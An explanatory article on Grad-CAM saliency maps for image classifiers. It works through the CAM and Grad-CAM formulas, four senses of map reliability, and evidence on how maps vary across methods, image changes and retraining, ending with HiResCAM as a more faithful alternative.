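# Training image classifiers to give consistent Grad-CAM explanations: methods, measures and evidence

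## What is a Grad-CAM map, and what would make it reliable?

Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, shows which parts of an image raised a neural network's score for a particular answer. It produces a saliency map, or map for short, which is a heatmap over the image showing how important each location was to the network's output. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* (2016), and it is now a common tool for checking image classifiers. For example, a hospital that buys a tumor classifier would like some evidence that the network responds to the tumor and not to a label printed in the corner of the scan.

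Grad-CAM maps can change when someone flips the image, replaces Grad-CAM with a similar method, or retrains the same network from a different random start. Some researchers have tried to make the maps more stable by adding a term to the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) that penalizes unstable maps. But users may want more than stability, and a perfectly stable map can still mislead. Judging these methods requires understanding what a map computes and distinguishing the different things people mean when they call one reliable.

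### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and outputs one number for each class. A convolutional neural network does this in layers, each of which slides a set of small filters across the output of the layer before it. A filter produces a large number where it meets the pattern it responds to and a number near zero elsewhere. The resulting grid of activations is called a feature map, and a layer has one for each of its filters, or channels. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) describes a feature map as a map of where some visual pattern is present. The patterns are things like edges in early layers and come closer to object parts in late layers. Feature maps also get smaller in later layers, down to 14 by 14 cells in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard network of the mid-2010s.

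The rest of the network turns these last feature maps into one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Grad-CAM uses the score, not the probability. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave a reason for making the same choice when generating artificial images to suit a class. The probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score for "cat" fell, so a method that follows the probability may end up describing features of cats instead of dogs.

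The last ingredient is the gradient of the class score with respect to each activation in a feature map. This is the change in the score divided by the tiny change in the activation that produced it. If the gradient is 0.5, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. The software that trains networks can compute all these gradients efficiently in one backward pass. However, gradients only describe the effect of small changes around the present values, and the effect of removing a pattern from the image entirely can be quite different.

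### Class activation mapping and its generalization

Grad-CAM grew out of an older method, the class activation mapping (CAM) of Zhou and colleagues. CAM applies to networks with an unusually simple ending. After the last convolutional layer, such a network averages each feature map into a single number, a step called global average pooling, and computes the score for a class as a weighted sum of those averages. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that training has attached to feature map $k$ for class $c$. Leaving out a constant bias term, the class score is

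$$S^c = \sum_k w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \right).$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so one can sum over feature maps first:

$$S^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \right).$$

The expression in the second pair of brackets gives one number per cell, and these numbers form the class activation map (CAM). Their average is the class score, so for a network of this kind, CAM shows exactly how the score divides among the cells of the last layer. It does not show how the score divides among pixels, because each activation depends on a patch of the image that is usually much wider than its own cell. The maps differ by class because the weights do. In one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" covered the round upper part and the map for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

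CAM works only with certain architectures. Many networks of the time had several layers between the last feature maps and the scores, and using CAM meant removing those layers and retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues reported that, for VGG-16 on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, this raised the share of images whose top prediction was wrong from 30.38 to 33.40 percent.

Their own method avoids the surgery by using a gradient where CAM uses a trained weight. It has four steps. First, compute the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every activation in a chosen convolutional layer, normally the last. Second, average the gradients over each feature map, which gives that feature map a single weight:

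$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}.$$

Third, multiply each feature map by its weight, add them all up cell by cell, and replace negative results with zero. The usual name for this last operation is ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k \right).$$

Fourth, enlarge the small grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighboring cells.

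On a network of the CAM type, Grad-CAM produces the same map as CAM, apart from the ReLU and a constant factor that disappears when software rescales the colors. This is because the class score rises by $w^c_k / Z$ for each unit of activation in any cell, so the average gradient is also $w^c_k / Z$. In other networks, the gradient varies from cell to cell. Averaging discards that variation, which weakens the link between the map and what the network computed. However, Grad-CAM runs on almost any convolutional network without retraining, and $y^c$ can be any output that has a gradient, such as the score of a word in a caption.

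### A worked example

Take a network whose last layer has two feature maps on a grid of 2 by 2:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose that the first feature map responds to pointed ears and the second to a dog's muzzle, and that the class is "cat". Suppose also that the network is of the CAM type, with trained weights of 2 for ears and −1 for muzzles. The two feature maps average 1 and 0.5, so the score for "cat" is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5.

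With four cells in the grid, the gradient is 2/4 = 0.5 everywhere in the first feature map and −1/4 = −0.25 everywhere in the second. These are the Grad-CAM weights. The weighted sum is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and after the ReLU the map is 2 in the top left and 0 elsewhere. Enlarged to the size of the photograph, it shows a warm patch over the ears that fades toward the other three corners.

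The discarded −0.5 was evidence against the class. The cells add up to 1.5 before the ReLU, which is the class score, and to 2 afterwards, which is what the score would have been without the muzzle. Someone who sees only the finished map cannot tell the bottom right corner, where something lowered the score, from the two corners where nothing affected it. Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values because they thought these probably belonged to other objects in the picture. When they drew boxes around the hot regions and compared them with hand-drawn boxes on ImageNet, the error rate was 59.65 percent with the ReLU and 74.98 percent without it. This is a good argument for using the ReLU to find the cat, but a weaker one for using it to explain the score, which the muzzle also affected. The same paper offers a variant for explaining the score, which flips the sign of the gradients.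 In the example, the variant gives 0.5 in the bottom right and 0 elsewhere, marking the region whose removal would raise the "cat" score.

Software commonly rescales each map for display so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. If the map's values at the ears were a hundred times smaller, and the image had no other positive evidence, the picture would look the same, so colors can't be compared across images. The map is also coarse. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, a 14 by 14 grid has one cell for every 16 pixels, and Selvaraju and colleagues suggested this coarseness as a reason why their maps missed the thin frames of bicycles. Earlier layers have finer grids, but in the group's tests, the earlier the layer, the worse its maps located objects.

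### Other ways to make a map

Grad-CAM is one of several kinds of saliency method. The simplest is the input gradient of Simonyan and colleagues, which skips the feature maps and takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. The pixel's importance is the largest size of that gradient across the three color channels. Perturbation methods change the image and record how the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus's *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), an early example, covers one part of the image at a time. These methods measure an effect directly, but they need a new run of the network for each covered patch, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

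The third family consists of methods derived from CAM. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 papers on such methods and found that most keep the weighted sum of feature maps but change how the weights are calculated. Grad-CAM++ emphasizes cells with strong positive derivatives, which helps when an image holds several objects of one class. LayerCAM weights each cell by its own positive gradient, so it can produce usable maps from earlier and finer layers. Score-CAM uses no gradients. It masks the image with each feature map, runs the masked image through the network, and uses the resulting class score as the weight. Ablation-CAM removes each feature map in turn and measures how far the score falls. Eigen-CAM takes the main component of variation in the feature maps and ignores the class, so its map need not differ between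 "cat" and "dog".

Grad-CAM needs feature maps, and many current image models have none in the original sense. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers, called a token. Attention layers then mix information among all the tokens. Often the model also has a class token, which represents no patch and which the network uses to make its prediction. Eshghi and colleagues describe several substitutes for the feature map in these models. Some methods use the attention between the class token and the patches, some trace relevance backward through all the layers, and some train prompt tokens for each class. They warn against treating raw attention as an explanation, because it shows how tokens exchange information, and a token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the result.

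Grad-CAM can be used on vision transformers with some changes. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, describe a common method that drops the class token and treats each dimension of the token vectors as a channel. It averages the gradients over the patch tokens to get the channel weights, computes the weighted sum for each patch, and arranges the results in the order of the patches. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) notes that plain CAM works unchanged for transformers that average their patch tokens at the end instead of reading a class token.

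Grad-CAM does not specify which layer of a transformer to use, where in that layer to compute the map, or whether to take gradients from the patch tokens or the class token. Wall and colleagues counted well over 100 plausible Grad-CAM maps for the same image and class in a single standard transformer. In their examples, some maps highlighted the dog in the photograph and others looked almost like the inverse. Maps from the final layer could be nearly blank, because only the class token feeds into the prediction there and the patch tokens have almost no gradient. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to transformers, 101 cited only methods for convolutional networks. Saying that a study "used Grad-CAM" on a transformer therefore does not identify a particular map.

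### Four meanings of "reliable"

People who call a saliency map reliable may mean that it has any of four properties. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) separates three of them: transformation consistency, localization and faithfulness. The fourth is agreement between methods, which users often encounter before the others.

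Two methods agree when, for the same network, image and class, they rank the locations of the image in much the same order. Agreement is reassuring, but the methods may share the same error. For example, if three methods all respond mainly to sharp edges, then given a photograph of a sailing boat, all three will highlight the mast and the hull, and their maps will match closely. If the network actually computed its score from the blue of the sea, so that painting out the boat would not change the score, all three maps are wrong about the network. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that it is informative only when the methods are meant to measure the same quantity. An input gradient measures the effect of a slight change in a pixel, while an occlusion test measures the effect of removing a whole patch. If a score has leveled off, so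 that small changes no longer affect it, the gradient can be near zero where the occlusion effect is large, and both can be correct.

Transformation consistency means that the map moves with the image. If $g(x)$ is the map for image $x$ and $T$ is a change that leaves the right answer as it was, such as a horizontal flip, then the map of the flipped image should equal the flipped map of the original:

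$$g(T(x)) = T(g(x)).$$

Mathematicians call this property equivariance, and a consistency loss rewards it during training. The Grad-CAM formula does not guarantee it for flips, because a trained filter is generally not its own mirror image and may respond differently to a mirrored pattern. The saliency method itself can also break equivariance. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) reports that some methods produced maps that failed to follow the input even on networks whose outputs do not change under the transformation. One cause was the baseline, a reference input that certain methods use to represent "no information". If the transformation alters the baseline, the map may not follow the image.

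A Grad-CAM map can be consistent and still highlight something other than the object. Suppose a photo agency stamps a round white logo, which looks the same in a mirror, in the lower left corner of all its horse pictures, and a network relies on the logo to identify horses. The map then highlights the logo. When the picture is flipped, the highlighted area moves to the lower right with the logo, so the map passes every flip test without ever highlighting the horse. A cue like this, which predicts the label in a dataset but isn't the feature people want the network to use, is called a shortcut.

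Localization is how well the map falls on a region that people have marked, such as a box around the object or a radiologist's outline of a tumor. It doesn't take the network's score into account, so a method can do well even if its maps contain no information about the network. For example, a method could ignore the network and highlight a disc in the middle of every image. In a collection where photographers centered their subjects, the disc would land on the object nearly every time. It would also pass the flip test, since a centered disc is its own mirror image.

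Faithfulness is how well the map reflects the parts of the image that affect the network's output. Akter and colleagues judge it by whether a specified intervention on the regions the map ranks as important, such as graying them out, changes the output. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) is stricter, requiring the map to pick out all the regions that substantially influence the output and no others. Without the last condition, a map that highlighted the whole image would pass, because it would include every region the network used. Both tests require changing the image and running the network again. Selvaraju and colleagues did this in the original paper, comparing Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 images. The rank correlation was 0.254, against 0.208 for CAM. They took this as a sign that Grad-CAM was more faithful, which is true relative to CAM, but a correlation of that size leaves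 most of the ordering unexplained.

A faithful map can miss the object entirely. For example, a network might tell trams from buses by the overhead wires. A map with all its heat on the wires would score zero against a box around the tram, but it would be faithful because erasing the wires makes the network's score for "tram" collapse. Faithful maps can also be inconsistent. Another network might recognize a bus by the route number on its front. If mirroring the photograph makes the number unreadable, the network relies on the wheels instead, and the heat moves there. Both maps are correct, because the network itself is inconsistent. A method that made only the maps consistent would hide the network's inconsistency. A loss that changes the network during training might remove it, though we would still need to check what the network then relies on.

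The horse logo has a real counterpart in PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs. Roughly one fifth of its horse images carry a copyright watermark in the lower left corner, according to *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020). *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) studied a classifier whose relevance map marked this watermark as the main evidence for "horse". The classifier no longer recognized the horse when the watermark was edited out, and it labeled a picture of a sports car "horse" when the watermark was pasted onto it. This classifier was of an older type, and a deep network trained for the same task relied on the animal itself. However, *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes a deep network, a VGG-16, that used watermarks in Chinese characters to predict the ImageNet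 class "carton".

A network can also rely on shortcuts inside the marked region, and localization does not detect them. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on images from a search engine, in which 78 percent of the doctors were men and 93 percent of the nurses were women. The network learned to use gender, and its Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair, which a box around the person would have contained. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82 to 90 percent.

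## Do saliency maps agree across methods, images and training runs?

Discovering that the doctor-and-nurse network relied on faces and hair required choosing a saliency method, a photograph and one trained copy of the network. Other choices might have produced different maps. The meaning of a difference between maps depends on which choice changed. Two methods applied to one network describe the same computation, but two separately trained networks may have learned different things.

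### Different methods, same network

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two said that they almost always use more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement, they meant differences in which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature counted for or against the prediction. They rarely meant differences in the importance values themselves, since 24 of the 25 thought that values from different methods weren't comparable.

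Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, takes the $k$ most important features according to each method and computes the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)\,|}{k}.$$

Suppose one method ranks the parts of a nurse's photograph as face, hair, hands, coat, badge, and another ranks them as hair, face, hands, coat, watch. With $k = 5$, the lists share four of the five features, so feature agreement is 0.8. Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists. Only hands and coat do, so rank agreement is 0.4. To compare whole rankings, the group used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods order all the features identically, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one order reverses the other.

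Their image experiment used ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on 1,449 photographs from PASCAL VOC. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, hide random combinations of image segments (here, the outlined regions that come with PASCAL VOC), run the network on the altered copies and fit a simple additive model to the outputs. These two agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90 and a feature agreement of 0.95. The other four methods use input gradients and score individual pixels. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the real one, and SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the image. The rank correlation between those two was 0.001, and the other pairs of gradient methods also disagreed strongly.

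These results don't show that perturbation methods are reliable and gradient methods are not. LIME and KernelSHAP are closely related, and they had to rank only a limited number of segments. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels to rank, and neighboring pixels with nearly the same content can move thousands of places in the ranking without a viewer noticing any change. Krishna and colleagues suggested that disagreement depends on how finely the image is divided. They didn't test Grad-CAM, and neither figure applies to it. On ResNet-18, the last convolutional layer gives Grad-CAM a grid of 7 by 7 cells, which is much closer to a small number of segments than to 50,176 pixels.

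Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, applied eight saliency methods, including Grad-CAM, to networks trained on chest X-rays. One dataset had outlines of pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and the other had boxes around signs of pneumonia. They scored each map by how well its values separated marked pixels from unmarked ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On a single architecture, InceptionV3, the average scores for pneumothorax ranged from 0.024 for a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients to 0.224 for XRAI, which assigns importance to whole regions. For pneumonia they ranged from 0.160 to 0.519. Similar maps could not have scored so differently, so the methods must have highlighted different areas. The scores don't show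 which method explained the network correctly, because they compare the maps with the disease.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) also compared maps with human judgment. Grad-CAM did best of the seven methods tested, but all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark, according to the summary in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a study of eye images. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind people on small abnormalities with complex shapes. This is roughly what one would expect from a coarse grid, and training the network better would not necessarily fix it.

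Grad-CAM and related methods can also make the same error. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use the bottom 24 percent of its input image, but Grad-CAM still highlighted parts of that strip. They traced the problem to Grad-CAM applying one weight to an entire feature map, as most of the other CAM methods they examined also do.

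In a second study, Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners what they do when explanation methods disagree. Of the 14 who had met disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules, such as trusting a favorite method or the most recent paper, five had no way to decide, and two proposed measuring faithfulness. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead treats the amount of disagreement between methods as something developers can control during training. Reducing it could spare users some confusion, though the methods might still agree on a mistake.

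### Changes to the image

When the method and network are fixed, only the image varies. Saliency methods fail most clearly under changes that provably do not affect the network's behavior. Kindermans and colleagues studied one such change, adding a constant to the whole input. According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, many saliency methods gave incorrect scores even though the shift did not affect the prediction.

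A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$. Add a constant image $m$ to every input, and replace the bias $b$ with $b - w \cdot m$. The new unit then computes

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b,$$

which is what it computed before. If every unit in the first layer gets the same correction, nothing later in the network changes, and neither does the gradient with respect to any pixel. But one popular method multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. A pixel with value 0.2 and gradient 0.5 has an importance of 0.1, and adding 1 to every pixel raises this to 0.6. The change comes entirely from how the method treats brightness, so here the explanation is at fault. Grad-CAM is immune to this particular problem. If the correction in the first layer is exact, all the feature maps and their gradients are the same as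 before, and so is the map.

Ghorbani and colleagues altered images too slightly for people to notice, and the maps changed drastically even though the network's predicted label stayed the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed measuring this fragility by how far the explanation moves relative to the change in the input, and also found that nearby inputs could receive very different explanations. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that neither the constant-shift study nor Ghorbani and colleagues' study specifically challenges CAM-based methods, so neither is direct evidence against Grad-CAM.

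Gradients can be this fragile because many networks consist of pieces that are each nearly or exactly linear. The gradient is nearly or exactly constant within a piece, but it can jump at the border between two pieces while the score hardly changes. For example, a toy network's score might be the larger of its two inputs. When the inputs change from (0.50, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.50), the score stays at 0.50, but the gradient changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which moves all the importance from the first input to the second.

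Grad-CAM's sensitivity to such jumps depends on the layers after the feature maps. In a CAM-type network, the channel weights are fixed after training, so the map before rescaling can change only as fast as the activations do. VGG-16 has several more layers between the last feature maps and the score, so its gradients can jump, although averaging them over the grid will dampen some of the jumps.

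Ghorbani and colleagues also searched deliberately for tiny perturbations that would disturb the map, so their result describes a bad case and not what happens to a typical photograph. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that gradient-based explanations of tissue slides, including Grad-CAM, are sensitive to ordinary variation in the scanner, the stain and the institution that prepared the slide. A hospital that replaces its scanner may therefore see different maps for the same kind of tissue, and would have to find out whether the network now relied on something else.

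Transformation consistency means that when an image is flipped, shifted or cropped, its saliency map changes in the same way. The 2023 paper on explanation invariance and equivariance, by Crabbé and van der Schaar, provided metrics for how closely a method achieves this. The failures in that paper came from the saliency methods, since the networks' outputs did not change under the transformation. An ordinary photo classifier's output may change, so when its map fails to follow a flip, the network may be responsible.

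Part of Grad-CAM's response to shifts follows from the architecture. If a photograph moves 16 pixels to the right, the activations in VGG-16's last convolutional layer move one cell to the right, except near the edges. If it moves 8 pixels, the pattern falls between cells, and the network computes somewhat different activations for the same object. VGG-16's later layers also treat each position separately, so even a shift of exactly one cell can change the gradients and therefore the weight of every channel. In a CAM-type network, the weights would stay the same. The effect of crops is harder to predict, because enlarging a crop back to full size changes the object's scale, and the crop may remove background that the network was using.

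A recent measurement suggests that maps from current networks could be much more stable. In *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked with flips and similar image changes that don't alter the correct label. They report that a new training method raised the stability of attributions from 0.14 to 0.27 for ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, on 100 ImageNet classes. Whatever the scale, the score nearly doubled, so it must have started well below its maximum.

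### Retraining and changing the architecture

Training a network twice on the same data rarely produces the same network, because the random starting weights and the order of the images differ, and sometimes the split into training and test data does too. To measure how this affected saliency maps for X-rays, Arun and colleagues trained two copies of InceptionV3 and compared their maps for the same images. They then compared InceptionV3's maps with those from DenseNet121, which has a different architecture. All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The group compared the maps using structural similarity, which measures how closely two pictures match in brightness, contrast and structure and gives 1 for identical ones.

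Arun and colleagues used two similarity thresholds for each method. The lower was 0.5. The higher was the similarity between the outputs of pairs of networks they had trained to locate the disease directly, which was 0.976 for pneumothorax and 0.802 for pneumonia. On the pneumonia images, Grad-CAM exceeded 0.5 both between the two copies of InceptionV3 and between the two architectures. On the pneumothorax images, it did not exceed 0.5 in either comparison, and it never reached the higher threshold. SmoothGrad did much worse, with a similarity of 0.176 between two copies of the same architecture on pneumothorax.

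XRAI was the most repeatable method, scoring 0.643 for pneumothorax and 0.836 for pneumonia. However, its maps changed too little to pass the group's check when researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, so they may have been stable partly because they did not fully reflect what the network had learned. The cutoff of 0.5 is also fairly arbitrary, as it is the midpoint of the scale. Large areas that are blank in both maps can also raise the similarity even when the hot spots lie apart.

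*Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (Re Depaolini and Hasson, 2026) reports a larger experiment on retraining. The networks predict how authentic people will find an AI-generated image, on a scale from 0 to 100, and Grad-CAM takes the gradient of that prediction instead of a class score. The experiment used 1,367 images that 25 people had rated, and six pretrained networks: VGG16, VGG19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, which has a ResNet architecture but learned its features without labels.

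For each architecture, they trained ten variants with different random seeds and different splits of the images, and made maps for 138 images. They averaged the correlation between maps across all 45 pairs of variants. They also measured overlap by keeping only the highest-valued 5 percent of each map and dividing the area two maps shared by the area either covered. The table gives the averages and the correlation between the variants' predictions.

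| Architecture | Predictions: correlation | Grad-CAM: correlation | Grad-CAM: overlap, top 5% | LIME: correlation | LIME: overlap, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.52 |
| ResNet152 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| VGG19 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
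| VGG16 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.43 |

Four of the six architectures look almost perfectly repeatable under Grad-CAM, but the overlap scores show less agreement. These scores are closer to what a viewer notices, since people tend to look at the hottest spot. An overlap of 0.77 means that two maps share about 87 percent of their hottest pixels. DenseNet161's overlap of 0.41 corresponds to about 58 percent. Its variants made predictions about as similar as ResNet152's, so stable predictions do not imply stable maps. Stable maps did not identify the accurate predictions either. Across images, the relation between a map's consistency and the size of the prediction error was weak and not statistically significant.

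The design also made high correlations easier to get than they would be in ordinary retraining. Re Depaolini and Hasson froze the pretrained networks and trained only a small set of layers on top, because they had too few images to retrain everything. Every variant of an architecture therefore had the same feature maps $A^k$ for a given image, and only the weights $\alpha_k$ could differ. Before making the maps, the researchers also removed channels when doing so reduced the prediction error on the images they were going to explain. A correlation of 0.99 under these conditions means that new top layers usually used the fixed features in the same way. Retraining the whole network from scratch would change the features too, and the maps could vary a good deal more.

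Agreement was much lower between architectures. Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the ten maps from each architecture and compared the averages. Grad-CAM correlations were low to moderate on average and varied widely from image to image. LIME correlations were also fairly low. A third method, which covers small squares around each pixel and records how far the prediction falls, gave correlations near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks.

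Some of the architectures that disagreed were about equally good at the task. Barlow Twins' predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 and DenseNet161's at 0.63. This is what Re Depaolini and Hasson mean by non-identifiability: knowing how well a network predicts does not determine which explanation it will yield. Imagine that every authentic-looking image in a collection has both natural skin and plausible shadows, and that each cue gets a score, $s_1$ for skin and $s_2$ for shadows. If the two scores are always equal, then the networks

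$$f = s_1, \qquad f = s_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad f = \tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}s_2$$

all make identical predictions. A faithful map highlights the skin for the first network, the shadows for the second and both for the third. More images of the same kind will never reveal which network we have. An image with natural skin and impossible shadows would reveal it at once.

The experiment is a looser case than this example, because two networks whose predictions both correlate with the ratings at about 0.62 can still make their mistakes on different images. These networks probably did so to some extent, since the correlation rose to 0.73, higher than for any single architecture, when Re Depaolini and Hasson averaged the predictions of all 60 variants. Part of the disagreement between maps may therefore be associated with disagreement between predictions.

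### When the maps are right to differ

The VGG networks show why a difference in Grad-CAM maps between architectures need not be a fault. People's ratings of authenticity in this dataset correlated strongly with their ratings of image quality (0.84), so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by judging quality alone. Re Depaolini and Hasson checked for this by removing the linear contribution of the quality ratings. The VGG networks' predictions then had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while the other four networks kept correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps also looked different from the rest. If one network responds to blur and another to something specific to authenticity, their maps should differ.

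Architectures also disagreed in the covering experiment. Grad-CAM's averaging step cannot explain that disagreement, because the experiment records changes in the prediction directly. I wouldn't rely much on the near-zero correlations themselves, though. The method gives every pixel its own value with little smoothing, and the comparison used only one trained variant per architecture. Both would tend to lower the correlations.

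Whether maps should match depends on their purpose. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that explanations need not be the same across models, but they consider some robustness to retraining ideal. That makes sense for a radiologist who uses the map to find the disease, which is in the same place whichever network is used, but less sense for someone auditing a particular network. Arun and colleagues note that a chest tube in an X-ray implies a pneumothorax, because doctors insert the tube to treat one. If one training run produced a network that relied on the tube and another produced one that relied on the lung, low similarity between their maps would be a useful warning to the auditor.

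The same reasoning applies to a flipped photograph, such as the one of the bus whose route number became unreadable in the mirror, so that the network relied on the wheels. Jiao and colleagues argue that a faithful map should show this shift. Covering the wheels in both versions would test the two maps. If the score for "bus" drops sharply only in the mirrored version, the maps differed because the network used different evidence. If covering the wheels has the same effect in both versions, at least one of the maps is misleading. A loss that compares only the two maps penalizes the network equally in either case.

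## Does a Grad-CAM map show what the network used?

A Grad-CAM map that never changes can still misrepresent what the network used, and the formula itself can cause the error. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, so every cell in a feature map gets the same weight even if the later layers treat those cells differently.

### What averaging hides

Suppose a network's last convolutional layer has a single feature map with two cells, each with an activation of 3. The gradient of the class score is 2 in the left cell and 0 in the right one, so only the left cell affects the score. Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by the average gradient, which is 1, and produces the map [3, 3]. This map suggests that the two halves of the image mattered equally.

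Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed skipping the average. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by the gradient in its own cell and only then adds up the feature maps:

$$H^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k \right),$$

where $\odot$ stands for multiplication cell by cell. In the example this gives [6, 0], with all the heat on the left.

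Averaging the gradients can also hide evidence. Suppose two cells have activations 3 and 1 and gradients 2 and −2, and the score is the sum of the products, 6 − 2 = 4. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM's map is blank even though both cells affected the score. HiResCAM gives [6, −2] before the ReLU.

Real networks can benefit from treating cells differently. VGG-16 feeds its last feature maps into a layer with a separate weight for every position, so it could learn to count blue as evidence for "airplane" only at the top of a photograph. If the photograph showed a plane over the sea, Grad-CAM would apply the same weight for blue across the whole picture and highlight the water as well as the sky.

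Draelos and Carin proved that HiResCAM avoids this error in networks where a single linear layer turns the last feature maps into class scores. With a weight $w^{c,k}_{ij}$ for each cell of each feature map and a bias $b^c$, the score is

$$S^c = \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_k w^{c,k}_{ij} A^k_{ij} \right) + b^c.$$

The gradient with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^{c,k}_{ij}$, so the expression in brackets is HiResCAM's pre-ReLU value for the cell. These values add up to the score minus the bias. Grad-CAM replaces all the weights for a feature map with their average, so its values need not add up to that total.

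Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 on PASCAL VOC and computed the distance between each Grad-CAM map and the true contributions of the cells. For the ResNet variant, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for airplanes. HiResCAM's distance was zero for every class, but HiResCAM computes the true contributions by definition, so the experiment doesn't test it independently.

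Grad-CAM nevertheless did slightly better at outlining objects. The overlap between its maps and hand-drawn outlines (the area both covered divided by the area either covered) averaged 31.8 percent on the ResNet variant, against 29.1 percent for HiResCAM. Draelos and Carin also showed 250 pairs of maps to paid online workers, five for each pair. For most classes, the workers more often chose the Grad-CAM map as bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80 percent of the answers on focus favored Grad-CAM and 13 percent favored HiResCAM. The smearing that made Grad-CAM less faithful probably helped here, because classifiers often respond to a small, distinctive part of an object, and a map that spreads beyond that part covers more of the object.

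Spreading is less desirable in medicine. In Draelos and Carin's example CT scans, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs when a network predicted a lung abnormality, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall. A doctor who saw only the Grad-CAM map might have rejected a network that was using the right part of the scan.

### When averaging does no harm

The error can't arise in a CAM-type network, where only global average pooling and one linear layer come after the feature maps. The gradient is then the same in every cell of a feature map, so HiResCAM's map matches those of CAM and Grad-CAM up to scale. This applies to the output of the last block of a standard ResNet and to the final feature maps of a DenseNet or GoogLeNet. Draelos and Carin had to remove the global average pooling from their two networks so that the HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps could differ.

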